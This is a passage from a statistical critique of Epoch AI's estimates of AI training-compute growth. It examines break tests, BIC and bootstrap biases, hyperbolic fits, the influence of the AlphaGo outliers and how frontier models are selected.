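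Econometricians more often use the highest F from the search, called sup-F. Richard Quandt proposed the likelihood-ratio version in 1960 (*Structural Breaks in Time Series*, 2018), but nobody at the time knew how large the maximum would be by chance. Andrews worked out its distribution for a wide class of models in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). The critical values are much higher than those for a known break date. When one coefficient may change, the 1% critical value is 12.2 instead of 6.6.

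Those tables don't strictly apply to training compute, because they assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, and here that variable is the release date. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, also found that the tables perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the scatter is uneven.

### Simulating a world without a break

A more general solution is to simulate steady growth and see how often the search finds an equally impressive break. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend always doing this, even when suitable tables exist. For training compute, the steps would be:

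1. Fit the simple exponential to all the models and keep the residuals, the distances of the models from the line.
2. Create an artificial dataset by putting every model back on the line and then adding its own residual with a randomly chosen sign.
3. Run the whole search for a break on the artificial data and record the highest F.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose highest F is at least as large as the real one.

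Keeping each model's own residual preserves any differences in scatter between periods. Each simulation has to repeat the search for the break date, because the search inflates F and a simulation that kept the original date would leave that inflation out.

In Hansen's test for a break in US economic growth, the p-value depended heavily on how it was calculated. The largest test statistic was 27, with seven coefficients allowed to change. This gives p = 0.0003 if the break date is treated as known in advance, 0.008 under Andrews's distribution, and 0.106 by simulation, which is not significant. A separate test for a fall in the volatility of growth in the 1980s stayed significant under simulation, so simulation does not rule out every apparent break.

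Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give a recent AI example in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. They fitted trends to 17 frontier models and tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. For the quality of the models' final results relative to human experts', F peaked at 7.2 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. An ordinary Chow test at that date would give a p-value of about 0.008. They instead ran the same scan on 3,000 artificial series built from a single fitted line and its residuals. About one in eight had a peak at least as high, so p was 0.12 and they kept the single line.

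Their other measure was how much less computation a model needed than an expert to reach the same score. For this measure, F peaked at 26.5 on the same date, and fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series matched it. They then tested how robust the date was by resampling the tasks and runs. The break fell on the same date in only 48% of the resamples, and at nearby releases in most of the others. Choosing the break date again in each resample widened the 95% interval for the doubling time after the break from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

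### Several breaks, recent breaks and repeated tests

Growth may have changed more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that tests for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on until a test detects no more. Because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each test when looking for up to five breaks, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Starting the data in 2010, as Epoch AI did, excludes the best-established break in training compute and makes a single-break curve more reasonable.

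A break near the end of the data matters most to a forecaster and is the hardest to find. Hansen describes a separate test for it, also by Andrews. The test measures how far the latest models, say the last 20, depart from the trend as a group, then repeats the calculation for every earlier group of 20 consecutive models. If few earlier groups depart as far, the recent departure is unusual. The analyst has to choose the group size beforehand, because trying several sizes would bring back the search problem.

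False positives also become more likely if analysts rerun a test whenever new data arrive and stop at the first significant result. Vera-Valdés tested for accelerating warming at 432 successive end dates. In NASA's temperature series, the ordinary p-value fell below 5% in March 2016 and stayed there. After a correction for the repeated testing, the first significant result came in September 2023. The same problem can arise with a compute database that grows every month, since analysts can retest after each update.

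### Why a smooth bend can pass for a break

Simulation does not stop a break test from reacting to smooth acceleration. Vera-Valdés's proof that such tests eventually do so relies on the fact that two lines fit a curve better than one, wherever the split falls. For a quadratic with evenly spaced data, splitting the period in the middle removes 15/16 of the squared error that a single line leaves, and the two best-fitting lines meet at the split, as in a kink.

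If the true trend is a smooth curve, adding data averages out the random scatter but not the curve's misfit to a straight line. F therefore keeps growing as more AI models are added, even though nothing happened at the estimated break date. If the true trend is straight, the proportional improvement in fit from splitting it shrinks towards zero.

If a quadratic's growth factor rises from 4x/year in 2010 to 8x/year in 2024, the closest kinked line grows by about 4.8x/year until the start of 2017 and about 6.7x/year afterward. The two curves typically differ by only 0.04 orders of magnitude, or 9%, while individual models lie a factor of 60 from the trend, so no plausible number of models would be enough to tell them apart. An analyst who finds a kink should at least fit a quadratic too, since it has one parameter fewer because it doesn't need a break date.

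Even when a series has very clearly accelerated, the shape of the acceleration may be less certain. In the temperature data, BIC favored the quadratic over a constant rate of warming by 41 to 106 points, depending on the dataset, but over Vera-Valdés's gentler curve by only 8 to 22.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation scores a curve on data that it was not fitted to, so it needs no formula to penalize extra parameters. In the 10-fold version, the analyst randomly divides the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them and measures its squared errors on the tenth. The analyst repeats this for each group and averages all the squared errors to get the score. An unnecessary parameter tends to make the score worse, because it fits noise that the left-out models do not share. For a break curve, the analyst must search for the break date again in every round. Otherwise the left-out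 models will have influenced the choice of date.

One weakness of cross-validation is that almost all of the error comes from the scatter of individual models, which no curve of this kind can predict. Epoch AI's 10-fold scores for its four curves differed by about 1%, so shuffling the data into different folds could easily change the curves' ranking.

The other weakness, which matters more for forecasting, is that testing with random groups only measures how well a curve fills gaps. When a model from 2019 is left out, the fitting data still include models from 2018 and 2020. Two curves can fill such gaps equally well and still give very different forecasts for 2030.

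Expanding-window cross-validation fits a curve to earlier data and tests it on later data. In its 2026 study of AI capabilities, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest few data points, measured its errors on later ones, then added the next point and repeated the process. Before running the comparison, it chose the error over the following six months as its main score, and it also reported errors over periods of up to a year. To check whether the winner depended on one or two results, it dropped observations and ranked the curves again. It counted a curve as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal test.

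The expanding window is the better choice for a forecasting question, but its horizon has to suit the question. After six months, growth of 6x/year leads to only 1.2 times as much compute as growth of 4x/year, a difference too small to see among notable models. After three years the ratio is 3.4, but far fewer windows have three years of later data to test against, and those windows overlap heavily.

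It is also slow to detect a recent break. A kink curve can't predict a change that hasn't happened yet, and it gains an advantage only once the fitting data include several models from after the change. Random groups are better for a historical question, such as whether growth changed at some point between 2010 and 2020, because they use data from both sides of the change.

### Resampling the models

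Epoch AI used a bootstrap, which resamples the original data rather than simulating steady growth as described above. In each round, Epoch AI drew 333 models at random from the original 333, with replacement, so some models appeared two or three times and about 37% were left out. It then refitted every curve to that sample. The spread of the results over 1,000 rounds gives an interval for each growth factor, break date and score.

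Refitting the curves to resampled data is a good way to find out how much a result depends on particular AI models. It does not give the probability of seeing the result if growth were steady, because the resampled data keep any bend in the original data, real or accidental. If a kinked curve has the best BIC in 30% of the samples, that percentage is neither a p-value nor the probability that growth accelerated.

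The percentage is also biased towards the more flexible curve. Resampling duplicates some models along with their noise, and a flexible curve can fit the duplicated noise. For ordinary parameters, resampling raises the likelihood ratio by about one point per extra parameter on average, while the BIC penalty stays the same. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* reports a similar effect in a machine-learning method that selects among variables. When no variable was related to the outcome, the method still favoured variables with more categories if samples were drawn with replacement, but not if they were drawn without it.

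### Why hyperbolas are hard to fit

A hyperbola is easy to fit for a fixed singularity date T, because log compute is then a straight line in log₁₀(T − t). The analyst can try one T after another, as with break dates. More often, fitting software adjusts all three parameters together, in small steps from a starting guess. This can fail if T moves earlier than the newest model's date, because the equation then has no value for that model. It can also fail if the data do not bend upwards, because the best T is then infinitely far away and the software keeps increasing T until it reaches its step limit.

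Epoch AI discarded the resamples in which the hyperbolic fit failed. These were fewer than 5 in 1,000 in every analysis, too few to affect its intervals much. Fits that stop without an error can be more misleading, since they may stop at parameter values that aren't the best fit.

When growth is steady, noise bends the data slightly downwards about half the time. A hyperbola can bend only upwards, so the best-fitting one is then a straight line. The likelihood-ratio statistic needed for p = 0.05 is therefore 2.7 instead of 3.8, provided that the fitting procedure can return a straight line.

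Even a successful fit constrains the singularity date only weakly. The data determine the growth rate in the middle of the period fairly well, but many combinations of a and T give the same rate there. All the curves below grow at 5.3x/year in 2017.

| Singularity date | Growth in 2010 | Growth in 2017 | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 3.6x/year | 5.3x/year | 10.9x/year |
| 2052 | 4.0x/year | 5.3x/year | 8.0x/year |
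| 2080 | 4.5x/year | 5.3x/year | 6.5x/year |
| Never | 5.3x/year | 5.3x/year | 5.3x/year |

Curves with singularity dates of 2040 and 2080 stay within a factor of 5 of each other from 2010 to 2024 if they cross in 2017. A few unusually large models at the end of the data could move the estimate from one date to the other.

Vera-Valdés had the same difficulty when estimating from temperature data how sharply the trend curved. Exponents from 2 to 8 changed the residual sum of squares by at most 2.2%, although they imply very different future temperatures. Estimating the exponent also made acceleration harder to detect. After correction for repeated testing, the flexible curve showed significant acceleration at the 5% level on the full data in one of five datasets, compared with three for the curves of fixed shape.

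A best-fitting singularity date is nearly meaningless without an interval. To find the interval, the analyst can refit the curve for many possible dates and keep those that fit nearly as well as the best. If steady growth also fits nearly as well, the interval has no upper end. The fitted growth factor in the last year of data is more useful to report, because it stays finite even then and can be compared directly with the simple exponential's growth factor.

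## Results for all notable models

A straight line through the 333 notable models gives growth of 4.1x/year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. None of the three more flexible curves that Epoch AI fitted had a better BIC, although the hyperbola came close.

| Curve | BIC (90% interval) | BIC difference | Chi-squared p-value | Cross-validation error (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
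| Simple exponential | 1351.9 (1307.9 to 1390.0) | 0 | – | 3.27 (2.85 to 3.66) |
| Kink | 1358.1 (1307.7 to 1387.9) | +6.2 | 0.0107 | 3.27 (2.83 to 3.62) |
| Break with a jump | 1361.3 (1307.2 to 1388.3) | +9.5 | 0.0081 | 3.28 (2.81 to 3.66) |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 (1309.4 to 1391.9) | +2.7 | 0.077 | 3.24 (2.82 to 3.62) |

If all the curves were equally plausible beforehand, the BIC differences would correspond to odds of about 4 to 1 for the simple exponential over the hyperbola, 22 to 1 over the kink and 114 to 1 over the break with a jump. The last two columns do not support odds this strong. The cross-validation errors are within about 1% of each other, and the hyperbola has the lowest. The chi-squared test rejects the simple exponential in favour of either break curve at about the 1% level. An analyst using only one of the three methods could have reported steady growth, smooth acceleration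 or a break, depending on the method.

### A break with no clear date

Both break curves fit best with the break in December 2018. In the curve with a kink, growth after the break is 5.55x/year. Extrapolating at that rate instead of 4.14x/year gives 4.3 times as much compute after five years. In the curve with a jump, growth after the break is only 4.58x/year, presumably because the jump accounts for some of the rise that the kinked curve can fit only with a steeper slope.

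The data barely constrain the date of the change. The interval for the kink runs from November 2013 to October 2023, ten of the 14 years in the data, and the interval for the break with a jump starts seven months earlier. The estimated date of December 2018 is therefore too uncertain to be worth linking to a particular event.

Growth after the break is even less certain. The interval is 3.90x to 107,494x/year for the kink and 2.43x to 160 million x/year for the break with a jump. The implausible upper ends come from resamples in which the best break fell very late, with little more than the minimum of ten models after it. If ten models came out over seven months and scattered as widely as notable models usually do, a separate line through them would have a standard error of about 3.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 2,500 either way.

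The lower end for a kink is 3.90x/year, slightly below the overall rate of 4.14x/year, so the data are compatible with no acceleration. With a jump, growth could have slowed to as little as 2.43x/year.

### Why the p-values and BIC disagree

A p-value of 0.01 in favour of a break seems hard to square with a BIC that favours no break. Both come from the same likelihood ratio, which the article does not list but which its other figures pin down. The BIC difference is q ln n minus the likelihood ratio, where q is the number of extra parameters and ln n is 5.81 for 333 models. For the kink, q = 3 gives

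likelihood ratio = 3 × 5.81 − 6.23 = 11.2

A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds 11.2 with probability 0.0107, which is the published p-value. With q = 2, the likelihood ratio would be 5.4 and the p-value 0.068. The same calculation works for the other two curves.

| Curve | Extra parameters charged | Likelihood ratio | Resulting p-value | Published p-value | BIC difference with the usual charge |
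|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | 3 | 11.2 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 | +0.4 (2 parameters) |
| Break with a jump | 4 | 13.8 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | +3.7 (3 parameters) |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 3.1 | 0.077 | 0.077 | +2.7 (1 parameter) |

The kink's likelihood ratio of 11.2 is well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level with three extra parameters, but well below the 17.4 needed for a better BIC. The break with a jump has a likelihood ratio of 13.8, which is also between the thresholds for significance (9.5) and a better BIC (23.2). The two methods use the same improvement in fit and give different results only because BIC has a higher threshold.

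Some of the conflict arises because an ordinary chi-squared p-value does not adjust for the search for the break date. For the kink, the third parameter roughly makes up for the search if that parameter is simply surplus. For the break with a jump, one surplus parameter is probably not enough to make up for the search, in which case the true p-value is higher than 0.0081. A simulation of steady growth would settle this, but Epoch AI did not report one.

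### The extra parameter

A kink usually adds two parameters to the model, one for the change in slope and one for its date. Counting only these two lowers the BIC difference from +6.2 to +0.4, which changes the odds against the kink from 22:1 to nearly even. The preference for steady growth therefore depends heavily on counting an extra parameter that does not appear in the kink's equation.

This recomputation assumes that Epoch AI penalized the kink for three extra parameters and the break with a jump for four. Epoch AI's results for language models provide a check. The article does not state how many language models these results cover, but the kink and the break with a jump must both imply the same number. With three and four extra parameters, both imply 171 models. With two and three, they imply about 1,070 and 560, which differ and exceed the 333 models in the whole dataset.

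The extra parameter may be there because Epoch AI let the models scatter by different amounts before and after the break. Each break curve would then have a second scatter to estimate, which brings the parameter counts to exactly three and four. The cross-validation errors also support this explanation. If the scatter were constant, a likelihood ratio of 11.2 would mean that the kink reduced the squared error by 3.3%, yet its cross-validation error is no lower than the line's. Overfitting could explain that difference. But among frontier models, the kink's likelihood ratio would imply a 43% reduction, and the cross-validation error fell by only 15%. With about 90 models, a few extra parameters are unlikely to cause such a large gap. Much of the gain in likelihood probably came from a change in scatter.

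If so, it was correct to count three parameters. A kink with constant scatter is a special case of one with two scatters, so its likelihood ratio can't be higher than 11.2 and its BIC difference can't be lower than +0.4. By the same argument, the BIC difference for the break with a jump can be no better than +3.7. The p-value of 0.0107 would be evidence that the growth factor or the scatter had changed, without showing which, and the third parameter would no longer compensate for the search.

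Statisticians also disagree about how heavily to penalize a break date chosen by searching the data. The usual BIC counts the date as one parameter, but Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection*, cite simulations in which both AIC and BIC found too many breaks. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas, in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, propose a penalty that treats each break as equivalent to estimating three regression coefficients. If the date alone counts as three parameters and the changes in level and slope count as one each, the break with a jump has a BIC difference of +15.3.

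Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, found that a break date should count as three ordinary parameters in the AIC penalty if the curve jumps there, but as only one if the two lines meet. When the lines meet, moving the date slightly changes the curve only slightly, so in large samples the estimated date behaves like an ordinary parameter.

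With these penalties, AIC would rank the kink first, 7 points ahead of the straight line, or 5 if the kink is also penalized for a second scatter parameter. The break with a jump would beat the straight line by 2 to 4 points, and the hyperbola would beat it by 1. However, Nakajima and Ninomiya's derivation assumes that a break exists, which is the point in dispute, so the result is better evidence about which break curve to use than about whether to use one.

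There is also a precedent for counting each kink as three parameters. The US National Cancer Institute's software for finding kinks in cancer trends does so in its BIC3 option. In simulations, ordinary BIC tended to find too many kinks but was good at detecting small changes. The harsher penalty therefore reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a modest acceleration in training compute, which is the case a forecaster would most like to catch.

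Even if the BIC scores had been nearly tied, Epoch AI would still have chosen the straight line under the rule it later adopted. In a comparison of Chinese and other models based on data from January 2025, it treated BIC differences below 2 as undecided and compared cross-validation errors instead. If those errors were within 5% of each other, it chose the curve with the fewest parameters. The kink and the straight line both have an error of 3.27, so the rule would select the straight line. This is a sensible way to pick a summary, but it selects steady growth by default when the data don't clearly favor either curve.

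### What the resamples add

Epoch AI also reports how often each alternative model had a better BIC than the simple exponential across 1,000 resampled datasets. The kink did in 42% of them, the break with a jump in 46%, and the hyperbola in 24%, which seems to substantially support a break.

The break with a jump has the highest share even though it has the worst score on the real data. Its BIC difference of +9.5 lies outside its bootstrap interval of −13.1 to +9.0. In other words, about 95% of the resamples gave it a likelihood ratio above 14.3, while the real data gave 13.8. This is a clear sign of bias, because the interval should contain the value from the real data.

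*Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) explains where such a bias comes from. A test statistic calculated on a resample varies randomly around its value in the original data, which itself varies randomly around the true value. For a simple test of a mean, the paper calculates that a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 17% on resamples. The bias also affects BIC. With 333 models, an unnecessary parameter would improve BIC in 1.6% of original datasets but in about 9% of resampled ones.

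In *Bias-Corrected Bootstrap and Model Uncertainty*, Steck and Jaakkola (2003) worked out a correction for a different type of statistical model. The correction adds one point to the score for each parameter, so it would raise the penalty for a kink by two or three points. It does not adjust specifically for finding the kink's date by search.

The same reasoning gives the share of resamples in which each curve should have a better BIC if its parameters were all of the ordinary kind. The square root of the hyperbola's likelihood ratio is 1.77, and the hyperbola has a better BIC only if this value reaches 2.41. On resampled data the value varies around 1.77 with a standard deviation of about 1, so it should pass 2.41 about 26% of the time.

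| Curve | BIC difference, real data | BIC difference, 90% interval over resamples | Share of resamples with a better BIC | Share expected with ordinary parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | +6.2 | −10.2 to +8.4 | 42% | about 28% |
| Break with a jump | +9.5 | −13.1 to +9.0 | 46% | about 22% |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | −4.3 to +8.6 | 24% | about 26% |

The hyperbola's 24% is close to what its likelihood ratio predicts, so it adds almost nothing to the p-value of 0.077. The break curves won far more often than predicted, probably because Epoch AI repeated the search for the break point in every resample. A few copies of one unusually large model near the end of the series can look like a new trend. A second line that can start at any height fits such a cluster most easily, which would explain why the break with a jump gains the most.

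The hyperbola's interval extends to +8.6, but a hyperbola that could straighten into an exponential would never score more than 5.8 points worse than the exponential. The fitting problem seen with the frontier models therefore affected some resamples here too, and may have slightly reduced the hyperbola's number of wins.

The appendix labels its intervals as 80% in the text but 90% in the column headings. The headings are probably right. If the models scatter normally, resampling 333 of them should produce a BIC interval about 85 points wide at 90% and 66 points wide at 80%, and the published interval for the simple exponential is 82 points wide. If the published intervals were 80% intervals, the 90% interval for growth would widen from 3.7–4.6x/year to about 3.6–4.8x/year.

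### The hint of acceleration

The strongest hint of faster growth comes from Epoch AI's check of how well someone could have predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra when GPT-3 came out. For this check, Epoch AI fitted the trend using only notable models released from 2010 to June 2020. Training compute grew 3.2x/year in those models (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8), compared with 4.1x/year over the whole period.

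The two intervals overlap slightly, but the overlap understates the difference because both estimates use the models released before mid-2020 and so share much of their error. If the scatter is constant and growth is steady, the variance of the difference equals the variance of the earlier estimate minus the variance of the later one. Using the published figures, the estimates are roughly three standard errors apart, which would rarely happen by chance. Epoch AI chose June 2020 with hindsight, when GPT-3 was already famous as the start of a new phase of scaling, but not because that date gave the biggest contrast.

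The hyperbola also gives some evidence of acceleration. Because it can only bend upwards, its p-value of 0.077 should be roughly halved, to 0.04. This evidence comes from the same models, so it is not independent, but it does not depend on a date chosen by search.

A more serious concern is that the models from before and after 2020 may not be comparable. Epoch AI's scores imply that 171 of the 333 models, about half, are language models released since June 2017. These began well below the largest systems in other fields and grew much faster than notable models overall. As their share of the database increased, they could have made the combined trend steeper even if no developer had sped up its own scaling. The steeper trend would accurately describe notable models, but it would be a poor guide to future growth once language models had caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

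The choice of models can also change the estimate by more than the apparent acceleration. Epoch AI's 2022 analysis of 98 models found growth of 4.4x/year from 2010 to early 2022 (95% interval 3.8 to 5.3), while the enlarged database gives 3.2x/year up to June 2020. The extra 20 months in the 2022 analysis can hardly explain the gap, so much of it probably comes from the models that Epoch AI added later. If the 2022 estimate had been the baseline, the 4.1x/year found in 2024 would have looked like a slight slowdown.

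Epoch AI concluded that no rival model was robustly better than the simple exponential, but that it could not rule out an acceleration. It tentatively recommended summarising recent growth as 4–5x/year. The results support the first two conclusions, although the case for steady growth is weaker than the BIC differences suggest. Epoch AI's remark that the hyperbola did better in "many bootstrap samples" is misleading, because both break curves beat the exponential in far more samples, and even their shares of the samples mean little.

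The recommended range is a reasonable description of the past. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, puts growth since 2010 at 4.4x/year, well inside the earlier interval. The range is less secure as a forecast because, although it includes the growth rates from the simple exponential and from after the break with a jump, it leaves out the 5.55x/year after the kink, which the data on notable models do not rule out.

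## Results for the largest models

The same curves and scores clearly show that growth slowed around 2018 for frontier models. A straight line through every model that was among the ten largest when it was released gives growth of 5.3x/year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7). Both break curves score much better than that line on BIC, and they score better in every resampled dataset. The hyperbola, which can only bend upwards, never scores better than the line.

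Epoch AI ran the analysis with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's two outlying Go programs.

| AlphaGo models | Curve | BIC difference | Cross-validation error | Growth after break (90% interval) | Break date (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Simple exponential | 0 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Included | Kink | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3x/year (2.8 to 4.1) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
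| Included | Break with a jump | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4x/year (3.7 to 5.3) | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
| Included | Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 1.02 | – | – |
| Excluded | Simple exponential | 0 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Excluded | Kink | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2x/year (3.6 to 4.9) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
| Excluded | Break with a jump | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x/year (3.8 to 6.0) | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 to Jun 2020) |
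| Excluded | Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0.76 | – | – |

Taken at face value, a BIC difference of −37.9 means odds of more than 100 million to one in favour of the kink.

Adding data from the four years after June 2020 raised the estimated growth rate for notable models from 3.2x to 4.1x/year, but lowered the estimate for frontier models from 6.9x/year (5.9 to 8.0) to 5.3x/year. This fall is about 3.4 standard errors, calculated in the same way as for notable models.

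Extrapolating the frontier trend from mid-2020 would have overestimated the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Growth of 6.9x/year from GPT-3 would have reached about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Gemini Ultra's. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How two Go programs bend the line

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that they used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next model of similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, came out in 2020, and no other game-playing model had reached that scale by spring 2024.

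The two AlphaGo models date from 2017, in the middle of the period from 2010 to 2024. Very high points in the middle of the data raise a straight line but barely change its slope, so the overall growth rate is almost the same with the two models (5.26x/year) as without them (5.30x/year). A kinked line bends in 2017. The two models raise the line at the kink, so it has to climb more slowly afterwards to reach the models of 2023 and 2024. This lowers growth after the kink from 4.2x/year without the AlphaGo models to 3.3x/year with them. If both kinked lines end at the same level in May 2024, the line fitted with the AlphaGo models is about four times higher at the kink than the line fitted without them.

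The outliers also keep other models out of the ranking. The published p-values and BIC differences imply 91 frontier models with the AlphaGo pair and 96 without it, so removing the pair added about seven smaller models. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar effect among record-setting models. Without the pair, the number of models that set a record from 2016 onwards rose from seven to nine, and the share of variation explained by a straight line rose from 66% to 93%.

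Allowing a jump at the break gives a faster recent rate because the second line can start well below the AlphaGo models and climb more steeply. The rate is 4.4x/year with those models in the data and 4.8x/year without them. The four estimates of recent growth range from 3.3x to 4.8x/year. Over five years, compute would grow about 410-fold at the lowest rate and about 2,600-fold at the highest.

Epoch AI prefers the kinked fit that excludes the AlphaGo models, which gives growth of 4.2x/year. It argues that these models are not typical of modern machine learning, because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. Excluding them for this reason is reasonable, and it weakens the finding of a slowdown, since the slowdown is smaller without them.

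The shape of the change is still uncertain. Without the AlphaGo models, the BIC scores of the two break curves differ by less than two points, and the interval for growth after the jump includes the overall rate of 5.3x/year. Frontier compute may have dropped below its earlier path once, around 2018, and then kept growing at close to its old rate. Fitting a curve that jumps in level but keeps the same growth rate would test this directly.

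### Which models count as the largest

The estimated growth rate depends on how the largest models are defined. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) classed a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for models published within two years of it. With the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7x/year (3.4 to 4.0) from 2010 onwards, compared with 5.3x/year for models that were among the ten largest at release.

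Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, compared several such rules on training costs. All but one gave similar trends. The exception, which picked the models furthest above the trend line, set an artificially flat floor that left out many early models and made costs appear to grow more slowly. They preferred the running top ten because adding many small models to the database shifts the average and the trend line but doesn't change which ten models are largest.

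In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) used a third rule, which keeps every model with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. On Epoch AI's data, a line that bends downwards fit better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. Lohn also used AIC to put the chance that the straight line is better at one in fifty million. That figure is actually a ratio of how well the two lines fit after a penalty for extra parameters, and it doesn't account for the possibility that both are wrong.

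A single outlier can distort the trend more under the 10% rule than in a running top ten. AlphaGo Master used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, so even the previous record holder would have failed the rule once it came out. From then on, the rule admits only models with at least a tenth of AlphaGo Master's compute, and a group that starts that high can't rise quickly. In a running top ten, AlphaGo Master takes one place and the other nine still go to ordinary large models. Lohn's result agrees with Epoch AI's but adds little independent support, because both use the same database and the 10% rule exaggerates the effect of the AlphaGo models.

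Lohn did not extend the result to AI as a whole. Compute for all models might be growing more smoothly at a lower level, and testing that "requires a dataset that is representative of all models". The database of notable models isn't representative, because it selects for fame and success.

Epoch AI checked its definition by varying the ranking size from 5 to 20. The straight-line growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x per year, and a break with a jump beat the straight line in every resample at every size.

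| Size of running top | Growth, straight line | BIC difference, break with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x/year | −38.2 |
| 10 | 5.27x/year | −39.6 |
| 15 | 5.32x/year | −48.1 |
| 20 | 5.43x/year | −48.9 |

This is reassuring because the number of models counted as frontier has varied. One version of Epoch AI's data page defines frontier models as the top ten and another as the top five, and Epoch's current figure of 5x/year for language models also uses the top five. But the check doesn't test the effect of the outliers. The growth rate for the top ten matches the analysis that includes the AlphaGo models, and both models are in the running top five as well as the top twenty, so changing the cutoff within that range doesn't remove them.

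### Whether the ranking itself could create a slowdown

If a running top ten begins in 2010, the first ten models qualify automatically, however small they are, while later models must rank among the ten largest so far. The group therefore starts near the field's average and ends well above it. While that gap widens, the group's training compute grows faster than the field's. Once the gap stabilizes, the group's growth falls back to the field's rate, which would look like a slowdown even if the field's growth rate had not changed.

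Statisticians have studied a close relative of this problem, the chance that a new observation comes near or above the record when values scatter around a steady trend. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, derived an exact formula for scatter that follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail:

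chance of entry = (1 − e^(−c)) / [1 − e^(−c) + e^δ × (e^(−c) − e^(−nc))]

Here n is the model's place in order of release, c is the rise in the trend from one model to the next, and δ is the margin by which a model must beat the record. Both c and δ are in units of the distribution's scale. A negative δ includes models that fall short of the record, so Lohn's 10% rule corresponds to a δ of minus one order of magnitude.

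The distortion from a low initial bar is temporary. If compute grows 4x/year, with ten models a year and a scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude (the scatter among notable models), the second model has a 68% chance of entry, the tenth 22% and the fiftieth 9%, and the chance settles at about 8%. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review, reports that the rate of new records also settles to a constant for other kinds of scatter, as long as the scatter has a finite mean.

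The following simulation applies the same idea to a top ten of invented models. Compute grows exactly 4x/year throughout, and the models scatter around the trend by 1.8 orders of magnitude, at evenly spaced points of a normal distribution instead of at random. Four models come out each year from 2010 to 2015, and twelve each year from 2016 to 2023. This increase resembles the one in the 2022 dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, which had 20 models from 2010 to 2016 and 79 from the following six years.

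| Simulated years | Models released per year | Models entering the top ten per year | Average height of entrants above the true trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2013–2015 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 OOM |
| 2016 | 12 | 6 | 1.4 OOM |
| 2017–2018 | 12 | 5 | 1.6 OOM |
| 2019–2023 | 12 | 4 | 1.9 OOM |

A straight line fitted to the simulated top ten gives growth of 6.0x/year, although the true rate is 4x/year. The best-fitting kink is in 2019, with growth of 6.9x/year before and 3.9x/year after, close to the results from the real data. Most of the false slowdown comes from the growing number of models, since the largest of twelve models usually exceeds the largest of four. With ten models a year throughout, the top ten reaches its final height above the trend by 2013, far too early to explain a break in 2018.

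The simulation does not reproduce the strength of the evidence for a kink. The simulated kink has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, or under 10 if the scatter may also change at the break. The real frontier models give a ratio of about 51 with the AlphaGo pair and 35 without it. Selection does not easily produce a convincing kink because the scatter that lifts the later entrants also spreads out the early ones, which hides the bend.

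In the simulation, straight-line growth falls from 6.3x/year for the top five models to 5.3x/year for the top twenty, because a longer list is more like the whole field. The real growth rates barely change between those sizes. Selection therefore probably explains some of the fast growth before 2018, and some of the gap between 5.3x/year for the top ten and 3.7x/year under the older rule, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better test would simulate steady growth with the real release dates, then apply the ranking and the search for a break to each simulated dataset.

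### Language models catching up

The training compute of notable language models grew much faster than that of the field as a whole, rising by 9.5x/year (7.4 to 12.2) from June 2017 to May 2024. The period begins when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A straight line fit the data best, with a BIC more than 10 points better than that of any other curve.

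Searching these data for a break can easily produce a misleading result. The best date for a break with a jump was November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the estimated growth rate afterwards was 71x/year, which could be mistaken for evidence of a ChatGPT boom. But the interval for that rate runs from 3.9x to 9,773x/year, and the curve's BIC is 12 points worse than the straight line's.

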